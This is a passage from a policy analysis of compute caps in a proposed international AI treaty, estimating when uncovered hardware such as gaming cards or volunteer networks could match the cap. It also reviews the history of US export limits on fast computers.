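A model can also learn through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers or imitating its predictions. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the stronger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the stronger model, so a distilled model looks extremely efficient.

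*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded models known to be distilled. Scher kept them, which is the better choice for a treaty, because a developer with too little hardware would distill from a stronger model if one were available. Strong open models are already public, but companies can refuse access to closed ones, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

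Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the teacher's level but helps much less in going beyond it. Distillation is therefore a serious weakness for a treaty meant to stop anyone from matching today's best models, but it matters less for one meant to prevent superintelligence. A freeze would also limit the gains from distillation. Catch-up has been fast partly because better teachers appear every few months, and if the best teacher stays the same, there is a limit to how far developers can shrink the training run needed to reproduce its abilities.

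### Rates to use in a projection

A middle value of 3 for the years after a treaty assumes that the treaty would roughly halve the pace of progress from Ho's tenfold a year. Yearly factors multiply, so half the pace means the square root of ten, or about 3.2-fold a year. The assumption is a judgment, since no study measures how much a treaty would slow progress.

| Assumption | Fall in compute per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
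|---|---|---|
| Research limits work well, and data and scale stop contributing | 1.6 | 14.7 |
| The treaty halves the pace | 3 | 6.3 |
| The treaty has no effect on the pace | 10 | 3.0 |
| Scher's estimate, with no effect from the treaty | 20 | 2.3 |

A thousandfold is the gap between the Scher draft's cap and Astra.

The top of the range could be too low. If AI models take over AI research, progress might speed up sharply, even with no new chips. Ho thinks shortages of compute would probably prevent the most extreme speedup, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year at about 15%.

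Going from the slow to the fast hardware scenario (1.15 to 1.5) adds 0.27 to the formula's denominator, while going from 1.6 to 10 for algorithms adds 1.83, about seven times as much. The rate of algorithmic progress probably won't be constant. Catch-up would be fastest in the first years after a freeze, while developers still had unused published ideas and strong teacher models to learn from, so a projection with one average rate would put the early crossing dates too late.

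## Calculating when uncovered hardware matches the cap

Take the state that stockpiles gaming cards, and give every input its middle value.

1. The uncovered stock at the end of 2026 is 27 million H100-equivalents. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, that is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s.
2. The state can use about 0.06% of it, or 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
3. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the largest run the state could do, R0, is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.
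4. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, is 7.4 times as large, and ln 7.4 = 2.0.
5. Uncovered hardware grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, and ln 1.3 = 0.262. The state reaches 10^27 FLOP after 2.0 / 0.262 = 7.6 years, in 2034.
6. If the state only wants a model as good as Astra, and algorithms improve threefold a year, ln 3 = 1.099 joins the denominator. The wait falls to 2.0 / 1.361 = 1.5 years, in 2028.

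The state is already past caps of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and slightly past 10^26. At the same discounts, about 2,400 high-end gaming cards could reach the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, in 100 days. At $3,000 each, they would cost about $7 million. The Scher draft does not exempt gaming cards, but a treaty that did would let anyone with that money own them.

The volunteer network starts much lower, at 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and would reach 10^24 after 5.6 years of hardware growth. Some existing networks are faster. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the largest active network it could find for training over the internet, runs at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. But Templar's best-known run used data-center chips that a treaty would register.

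### Crossing dates

The table gives the year in which each developer could start a 100-day run of the stated size. The slow, middle and fast scenarios assume that hardware grows by factors of 1.15, 1.3 and 1.5 a year. The last three columns add algorithmic progress, by factors of 1.6, 3 and 10 a year.

| Developer | Run to match (FLOP) | Slow, hardware only | Middle, hardware only | Fast, hardware only | Slow, with algorithms | Middle, with algorithms | Fast, with algorithms |
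|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| State | 10^27 | 2041 | 2034 | 2031 | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Volunteers | 10^24 | 2037 | 2032 | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Volunteers | 10^25 | 2053 | 2041 | 2036 | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Volunteers | 10^26 | 2070 | 2050 | 2041 | 2036 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Volunteers | 10^27 | 2086 | 2058 | 2047 | 2040 | 2033 | 2030 |

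The hardware-only columns apply when the comparison is with legal developers who have the same algorithms. The other columns apply to a fixed capability, such as that of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. For a volunteer network and a 10^27 target, the middle date is 2058 in the hardware-only columns and 2033 in the others.

The state's dates are less certain than they look in the table, because its largest run could be 13 times smaller or larger than the middle estimate. At the low end, the state could do a run of about 10^25 FLOP today, and on hardware growth alone it would reach 10^26 in 2035 and 10^27 in 2044. At the high end, it could match Astra's compute now. Only the result for the 10^24 cap holds by a wide margin across the whole range.

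The volunteers' figure is uncertain by a factor of six, so they could already be at 10^24 FLOP, or hardware growth might not take them there until 2039.

The later a treaty freezes the frontier, the more compute uncovered hardware has to match. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest pre-training runs took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and will take 2 × 10^28 in 2028. If a treaty froze the frontier at the 2028 level at the end of that year, the state would need 3.3 years to match it, compared with the 1.5 years it needs to match Astra from the end of 2026.

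### Which input moves the date most

A tenfold error in the starting run or in the target moves the middle crossing date by 8.8 years if only hardware grows, and by 1.7 years if algorithms also improve threefold a year. The next table shows the wait in years when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values. It covers a volunteer network trying to match Astra's capability and a state trying to match a legal run of 10^27 FLOP.

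| Input | Range (volunteers; state) | Volunteers match Astra (middle: 6.2 years) | State matches a legal run (middle: 7.6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.6 to 10 a year | 3.3 to 11.4 | no effect |
| Hardware growth | 1.15 to 1.5 a year | 5.6 to 6.8 | 4.9 to 14.3 |
| Share of the uncovered stock | 0.01–0.05%; 0.04–4% | 5.5 to 6.7 | 0 to 16.4 |
| Running time | 40 to 270 days | 5.4 to 6.8 | 3.8 to 11.1 |
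| Slow connections | 0.08–0.6; 0.5–0.95 | 5.3 to 6.8 | 6.4 to 8.9 |
| Memory | 0.05–0.25; 0.5–1 | 5.5 to 6.7 | 6.3 to 8.9 |
| Utilization | 0.2–0.3; 0.2–0.5 | 6.0 to 6.3 | 5.7 to 9.2 |

For the volunteers, algorithmic progress moves the date by about eight years, and no other input moves it by more than a year and a half, so better measurements of home internet speeds or chip utilization would hardly change it. For the state, the number of cards it can buy matters most, followed by hardware growth and running time.

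The rate of algorithmic progress may depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, close to the scale of the volunteer network, from experiments that compared transformers with older networks. At that rate the volunteers would need 7.9 years to match Astra instead of 6.2.

A longer run helps less than it appears to in the table, because the training takes longer. With a 270-day run, the volunteers could start about nine months sooner than with a 100-day run, but they would have the finished model only three months sooner.

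The table leaves out error in the estimate of the world's total stock, which matters only if someone picks a usable fraction first and then applies it to a stock estimate. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) provides an alternative estimate. It multiplies yearly spending on graphics chips by the FLOP/s a dollar bought, subtracts the chips that have probably failed, and arrives at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. If that stock grows 1.3-fold a year, it will reach about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the state could use 0.06% of that, it would take 11 years to reach 10^27 FLOP instead of 7.6.

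The two stock estimates are closer than they look. AI Impacts measured speed using 32-bit numbers, and gaming cards are several times faster in the shorter number formats that developers use for training. But the AI Impacts total also includes the data-center chips that a treaty would cover.

### The price of a cluster just under the threshold

A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of p each year, the same cluster will cost $500,000 / p^n after n years. At p = 1.4, a dollar buys 29 times as much computing power after ten years, so the cluster would cost about $17,000 in 2035, before inflation, though this figure depends heavily on p.

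| FLOP/s per dollar, yearly factor | Basis | Price in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Slow scenario | $124,000 |
| 1.33 | All graphics chips, 2006–2021 | $29,000 |
| 1.40 | Chips used for machine learning, 2006–2021 | $17,000 |
| 1.49 | AI chips, 2023–2025 | $9,300 |

The two middle rates are the long-run trends from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

Gaming cards already cost less than this. On speed alone, 48 high-end cards match 16 H100s, and at $3,000 each they cost about $145,000. But an owner of RTX 5090s would reach the memory threshold at 40 cards.

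A buyer who still had $500,000 in 2035 could afford 29 such clusters. Running together at full speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 25 days, compared with two years for one cluster. The Scher draft relies on its ban on combining clusters to prevent this.

### When one gaming card reaches the threshold

Sixteen H100-equivalents perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Axiom Gaming's *GPU Performance Report* calculates speeds from manufacturers' specifications. In its data, the fastest graphics chips rose from 497 gigaFLOP/s in 2007 to just over 100,000 gigaFLOP/s (about 10^14 FLOP/s) in 2025, which is about the published speed of the RTX 5090. Speed therefore grew 1.34-fold a year. Longterm Wiki reproduces an Epoch AI analysis in which speed doubles every 2.3 years, or grows 1.35-fold a year.

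The threshold is 158 times the speed of the 2025 card. If speed grows 1.35-fold a year, a single card reaches it after ln 158 / ln 1.35 = 16.9 years, around 2042.

That date comes from comparing speeds in different number formats. The card's published speed is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers on circuits built for AI, which gaming cards also have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, which makes one card about three times as fast as its 32-bit figure. The threshold is then only 48 times the speed of one card, and the wait is 12.9 years. If the ratio holds for the best card of 2025, a single card reaches the threshold around 2038. It could happen a couple of years sooner, because the comparison uses gaming cards from the H100's generation, which came out in 2022.

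Physical limits may keep a single graphics card from ever reaching the threshold. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models graphics chips from the size of their transistors and the number of their cores, and assumes that transistors can't shrink much below the size of a silicon atom. The model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, with the fastest chips at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit numbers. The 2025 card is already at the bottom of that range. A card at the top of the range that ran three times faster in AI formats would still have only about a fifth of the threshold's speed.

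The model leaves out chips stacked in layers, new kinds of hardware and the AI circuits themselves, so its ceiling may be too low. The ceiling matters for the crossing dates because those in the 2040s and later all assume that hardware keeps growing 1.3x a year. That growth might continue for some time after individual chips stop getting faster, if factories keep making them more cheaply.

One card at the threshold would still take two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. Barnett describes a worse endpoint for a treaty, when a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks limiting AI by limiting compute would probably be infeasible by then.

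Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, but the formula can estimate when a single card could train a model as capable as Astra in 100 days. One high-end card at 30% utilization does about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, and Astra took about 1.2 million times as much. If cards get 1.35 times faster and algorithms improve threefold every year, the gap closes in ten years, at the end of 2036. Over that period, algorithms contribute a factor of 59,000 and faster cards a factor of 20.

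This is the least reliable number in the projection. It assumes that a model as good as Astra could be trained within one card's memory. It also assumes that algorithms improve as fast for tiny training runs as for huge ones, and the evidence is against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate one card would not be enough until about 2046.

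### Fixed budgets and a frozen frontier

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask a related question about a world without a treaty. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leader who starts at the same $1,000 and then spends 3.57 times more each year. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times more FLOP per dollar a year, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times more. A scaling law turns this effective compute, C, into the model's error in predicting text:

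error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute removes. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the error above 1.7.

The leader's advantage therefore grows at first and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues derive the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) / ln(1.4 × 2.8)] / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

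The gap peaks after 3.3 years. The paper places the start in 2017, when $1,000 was still enough for a leading model, so the peak falls around 2020. With the paper's numbers, the gap is 0.20 at its peak, 0.09 after ten years and about 0.01 after twenty. With an older scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

In the model, the meek developer keeps getting closer to the leader but never catches up. Assuming that investment stalls after five years makes little difference, because the leader already gets so little from extra compute. Even then, the gap doesn't close completely, because the leader still benefits from better chips and algorithms.

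A treaty that freezes the best models at a fixed capability changes this, because the leader stops improving and the meek developer catches up on a definite date. Each year of the race multiplied the leader's spending advantage by 3.57. Shared progress of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year offsets that in ln 3.57 / ln 3.92 = 0.93 years, so the meek developer needs a little over nine years to catch up after a ten-year race.

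A calculation from real prices gives a similar answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars, so $1,000 buys about 10^21. Training Astra took a million times as much compute. At the middle rates of improvement, 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms, a developer with $1,000 could match Astra in about ten years, around 2037.

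The scaling law also implies that a developer gets close to the frontier well before the crossing date. A run of 10^26 FLOP has a predicted error of 1.80, compared with 1.77 for 10^27. If this difference hardly mattered, the crossing dates for Astra would effectively be 1.7 years too late.

A tiny drop in error may still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a small set of words correctly, so a small improvement can reflect a new skill. When AI systems compete, the slightly better one may win most of the time. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure that their law holds for models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, as most leading models now partly do.

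Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best score on a hard multiple-choice test was catching up with the best score overall. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap to the leaders seemed constant or growing. The first comparison reflects the cost of using models, which falls faster than the cost of training them.

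### Common errors

Comparing speeds measured in different number formats can shift the estimated crossing date by a decade. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* lists an H100 at 26 × 10^12 FLOP/s or more with 64-bit numbers and 756 × 10^12 on its AI circuits, almost 30 times as much. Comparing a supercomputer's 64-bit speed directly with a threshold in H100-equivalents could put the crossing date up to 13 years too late if only hardware growth is counted.

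A larger mistake is to treat the world's stock as if one developer owned it, which makes every proposed cap seem to have failed long ago. For the state, leaving out the usable fraction overstates the largest run by a factor of 1,700, equivalent to 28 years of hardware growth. Even a company as large as Google used only about 0.01% of the world's graphics-chip and TPU capacity to train PaLM, its 2022 language model, by AI Impacts' estimate. The 0.06% assumed for the state is generous by comparison.

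Algorithmic progress is easy to count twice. One mistake is to multiply the developer's compute by three each year and also divide the target by three, which cuts the wait for the volunteers and Astra from 6.2 years to 3.4. Another is to include algorithmic progress when comparing a developer with a legal run at the cap, even though the legal developer has the same algorithms. This cuts the state's wait from 7.6 years to 1.5. Some published rates also combine several causes. The cost of using a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper, so a projection that uses this as the algorithmic rate and then adds hardware growth counts the hardware twice.

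Short trends are a poor basis for long projections. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, the first rate gives a 216-fold increase and the second a 16-fold increase. The projected price of a 16-H100 cluster also depends heavily on the growth rate assumed. If FLOP/s per dollar kept growing at its pre-mid-2024 rate of 6% a year for ten years, the cluster would cost $279,000 in 2035. At the later rate of doubling every year, it would cost $488.

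## An earlier case: US limits on exporting fast computers

The United States once tried to limit exports of fast computers by setting a speed threshold, which ordinary hardware kept overtaking. From 1992, exporters needed a license to sell a computer above that speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials mainly wanted to keep fast machines out of foreign weapons and codebreaking programs. Between 1994 and 2002 they raised the threshold seven times, to almost a thousand times its original level, and in 2006 they replaced the unit used to measure speed.

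The limits were set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware alone, and for scientific arithmetic the figure roughly equaled millions of FLOP/s.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The rule grew out of a 1984 arrangement with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that the two governments at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, which the Commerce Department published in February 1992.

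Desktop machines passed that limit within about a year. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise it because the company's desktop workstations now counted as supercomputers. Clinton's administration proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The limits below applied to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Until August 2000, military buyers there had a lower limit, initially 2,000 MTOPS. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The dates are when the limits were published or announced, and some increases took effect later.

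| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Times the previous limit | Months until the next change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 | – | 24 | Supercomputers could help develop nuclear weapons and missiles |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | 23 | New technology, and a drive to increase exports |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | 42 | Machines this fast would be too common to control by 1997 |
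| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 7 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 6 | Faster mass-market processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 5 | Machines of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 12 | Fast computers were widespread, and people could link personal computers together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 51 | Servers with 32 processors due in early 2002 |

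The eight limits lasted 21 months on average, and four lasted a year or less. The limit doubled every year on average over the ten years to January 2002, while uncovered hardware today grows only 1.3-fold a year in the middle scenario. Faster chips explain only part of the difference. Makers were also putting more processors into each machine, and the government wanted to help American companies sell abroad.

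A single desktop computer took longer to reach the later limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the fastest exceeded the 1996 limit of 7,000 eight years after officials set it. Sixteen of the fastest together would have matched the 2002 limit.

Congress made it harder for the limits to keep up with faster computers. A 1997 defense law required the president to justify each increase to Congress, and exporters had to keep reporting planned sales above the old level for another six months. Under that rule, the reporting level was due to rise to 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001, a month after Clinton announced a limit of 85,000. If a limit has to double every year, a six-month wait leaves it about 30% too low.

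### The lowest limit that can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that an export limit works only if it is set above the speed of computers that are too widespread to control. Below that level, foreign buyers can get the machines anyway, so the rule only costs exporters money and makes the government look ineffective.

To find the level, Goodman and colleagues judged how hard each model was to track from its size, its age, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers sold it, and the price of its cheapest version. Companies told them that tracking became difficult between 200 and several thousand units. Machines priced below about half a million dollars were also harder to track, because many university and corporate departments could buy them out of their own budgets.

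In mid-1995 the fastest computers that export limits could not effectively control were multiprocessor machines from Silicon Graphics and Cray. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its model through a large dealer network. A buyer could get a small version, with a speed well below the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors later without the maker knowing.

The study assumed that a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when many are in use and owners start reselling them. Machines that went on sale in 1995 would therefore set the lowest workable limit for 1997, which made short forecasts fairly easy. The study put that limit at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

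A limit also has to be low enough to block important uses. Goodman and colleagues compared the speeds with the needs of roughly 600 military applications. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export rules could no longer keep anyone from running them. Others, such as designing underwater sound sensors, clustered just above 7,000, and military weather forecasting needed 10,000 or more. A limit between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS could therefore still be useful.

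That range kept moving because uncontrollable machines got faster and the speed needed for a given application fell as programmers improved their algorithms. Once uncontrollable machines were fast enough for an application, the limit no longer protected it. This is the same calculation as the crossing date, with a weapons program in place of a training run. Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating it at least once a year, because they trusted few detailed projections more than a year ahead.

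### How the estimates held up

In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the rules, said the 1995 predictions had been correct because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. That was an easy test, since the study had already put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that speed in 1995.

The study's forecast for the end of the decade, more than 16,000 MTOPS, is harder to check. In August 2000 officials expected a four-processor machine of about 24,000 MTOPS that fall. That speed fits the forecast, but under the study's rule such a machine would not become uncontrollable until 2002. By then officials were raising the limit to allow for hardware that makers expected to sell within six months, rather than waiting until two years after a machine went on sale. This helps explain why the limit rose three times in about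 a year.

The 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It was getting harder to find a very important application that a hostile country would pursue and that required a computer the government could still control.

### The auditors' criticisms

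In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programs for Congress, criticized both the studies and the officials who used them. GAO found that the 1995 study had no empirical evidence that machines were uncontrollable, had never calculated what tracking them would cost, and used vague cutoffs. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the level the study considered enforceable. GAO also found that foreign makers were not freely selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia.

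Enforcement was also weak. After the 1996 rise, export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and companies had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American officials could visit exported machines to confirm where they were, but could not tell from a visit what they were used for.

The most serious problem was that buyers could link many small machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit officials set fifteen months later. No export rule stopped buyers from purchasing the parts one at a time. A research center in India, a third-tier country, had built such a cluster.

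However, clusters were not perfect substitutes. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Goodman and colleagues had found that the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters worked well when each processor could work alone for a long time, but badly on problems such as weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange data.

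In 2002, government departments still disagreed about whether clusters had made effective control impossible. The State Department thought they had, while a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. By then GAO's main worry had changed. It objected in *Export Controls* (2002) that the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

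That limit was also based on a bad forecast. Computer makers had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The overestimate may be one reason the last limit survived for more than four years. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs, so the rule now protected very little.

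### A new unit in 2006

MTOPS was a poor measure by then. GAO had reported in 2000 that the measure depended almost entirely on a processor's clock speed and ignored memory and the connections between processors. A machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required them.

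In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second, with a weighting. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2006), MTOPS was difficult to calculate and ranked computers badly. The notice also mentioned the continued growth of clusters, a problem that a better unit could not solve. GAO had examined three alternative measures in 2000 and found that none solved it.

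### What carries over to a training cap

The idea of a lowest workable limit also applies to a training cap, where it is the largest run that someone could do on uncovered hardware. On the middle estimates, if a treaty exempted gaming cards, only a cap of 10^27 FLOP would pass the Stanford test against a state that stockpiled them, and only until about 2034. Against a volunteer network, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would pass until about 2032.

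The cluster threshold in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is closer to the old export limit, because both restrict speed. It avoids the mistake that GAO criticized, since it counts all connected chips together instead of rating each machine alone. But by the Stanford study's price test, it is already too low to enforce easily. Half a million dollars in 1995 is worth about $1 million today, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would compensate by tracking AI chips from the factory, which the export rules never did for computers.

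FLOP could also go out of date as a unit, as MTOPS did, because a chip's speed varies with the number format by much more than the factor of two that GAO complained about.

The main difference is that the old rule limited the speed of a single exported machine, while a cap limits the total work in one training run, wherever it happens. Under the export rule, a buyer with a slower machine could run it for longer, but a cap would count the work done in those extra hours. At 190,000 MTOPS, a computer would need about 170,000 years to do 10^24 operations.

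A foreign laboratory could usually buy ordinary computers and link them without breaking any American rule. But under a treaty, a training run above the cap would be illegal on any hardware, so a developer would have to hide it from employees, inspectors and intelligence agencies. A cap below the Stanford study's workable level could therefore still restrain companies and governments that obey the law or fear being caught. However, inspectors would have to learn what a machine was doing, which the visits to exported computers never showed.

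The officials who set export limits also knew more about what they were trying to prevent. By 1998 researchers had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and nobody has a similar list for AI. Officials could use the list to see which applications each increase in the limit would let foreign buyers run, although GAO found that they considered only 22 of the 172 in August 2000.

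Each rise in the export limit mostly gave up control over machines that buyers could already get, or soon would, whereas raising a training cap would let every legal developer train a more powerful model. Better algorithms already let developers train more powerful models under a fixed cap each year. A treaty that raised its cap whenever ordinary hardware caught up, as the export rules did, would stay enforceable but allow increasingly dangerous models.

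Some of the increases were quick only because the United States acted alone. In 2002 it raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stayed at 28,000, and State Department officials warned that this could make later agreements harder to reach. A cap that several governments have to change together would probably change more slowly than the MTOPS limits did.

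## Keeping a cap meaningful as hardware improves

When ordinary computers overtook the American export limits, officials raised the limits. Governments that wanted to keep AI capability fixed would instead have to lower the training cap as algorithms improve. They could also put more hardware under the rules, slow the progress of chips or algorithms, or accept that the cap will expire. The formula gives a rough estimate of how each choice would change the crossing date.

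### Lowering the cap

To cancel threefold annual algorithmic progress, the treaty's governing council would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year. Uncovered hardware grows 1.3-fold a year, so the ratio of the cap to the largest uncovered run would fall 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3).

The table applies this to the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last column uses the middle estimate for a volunteer network, which could do 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days at the end of 2026.

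| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap | Largest cluster that would still need two years | Volunteers' largest run, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days | 16 H100s | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days | 5.3 H100s | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 H100s | 14 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 H100s | 53 |

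The volunteers would pass a fixed cap in 2032 but a falling one early in 2028. A state with a stockpile of gaming cards would pass a 10^27 FLOP cap in 2034 if it stayed fixed and in 2028 if it fell. Neither could train a given model any sooner under the falling cap. The lower cap holds back the legal developers, who would otherwise stay ahead for longer.

The cluster threshold has the same problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors monitor would have to fall threefold each year to keep the same control over capability. A high-end gaming card has about a third of an H100's speed, and the best cards get about 1.35 times faster each year. The threshold would therefore fall to the speed of a single gaming card after about 2.8 years. This would take five years if limits on research slowed algorithmic progress to 1.6-fold a year, and 18 months if progress were tenfold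 a year.

The cap may not have to fall that fast. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to come down. Society may learn to manage a given level of AI, and defenders may gain as much from it as attackers, so a model that is dangerous today may be less dangerous in five years. This argument is stronger for risks such as cyberattacks than for superintelligence, the risk the Scher draft is about. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a defense against a superintelligence, and they expect some other technologies, perhaps biological weapons, to favor the attacker too.

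Lowering the cap also burdens smaller developers. As algorithms improve, more startups and universities can train models at any given level of capability, and Heim and Koessler note that a falling threshold puts more of them under regulation. They call this a regulatory dilemma, because the same progress is a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Under a treaty that bans training above the cap, these developers would lose the right to train such models at all.

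A higher cap would also be easier to defend politically and to enforce. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds warned that governments may dismiss 10^24 FLOP as extreme, because the EU starts regulating at 10^25 and California at 10^26. Another thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, about what one H100 can do in a day. Nobody could enforce a cap that low, so the commenter wanted a plan that doesn't depend on one. MIRI agrees that large runs are easier to detect, but gave this little weight when choosing its thresholds.

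### How much more hardware the treaty would have to cover

To keep the same ratio between a falling cap and usable uncovered compute, governments would have to cover more hardware every year. If the cap falls threefold a year, uncovered compute has to fall threefold a year too, although it would otherwise grow 1.3-fold. After one year, governments would have to cover 74% of the compute that would otherwise be uncovered, rising to 93% after two years and 98% after three.

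The first step might be tolerable, because most of the computing power a volunteer network could use is on graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory, and few households own one. By the third year, governments would need to cover ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible, and consider it morally undesirable even if it is.

Extending the rules once to cover 90% of usable uncovered compute delays the crossing date by 8.8 years if the cap stays fixed, but by only 1.7 years if the cap falls threefold a year. Wider coverage therefore works best when something else is also slowing algorithmic progress.

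### Smaller clusters and a memory limit

Scher and colleagues already consider lowering the cluster threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. An owner just under the new threshold would need four years instead of two to reach 10^24 FLOP. But algorithms that improve threefold a year would cancel that gain in less than eight months.

The change would also make the inspectors' job harder. The team thinks that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects real difficulty below 100. It chose 16 partly because even smaller clusters are so hard to find. Barnett adds that a lower threshold would make the search more intrusive, because inspectors would have to look into smaller businesses and more private premises.

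The original definition of a covered cluster was based only on speed. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a researcher simulated how well someone could train a large model on many small unregistered sets of chips. MIRI then added a 1,280 GB memory limit. It estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret run of that kind and makes the developer use five times as many sites, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more to find. The simulation extrapolates from small published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

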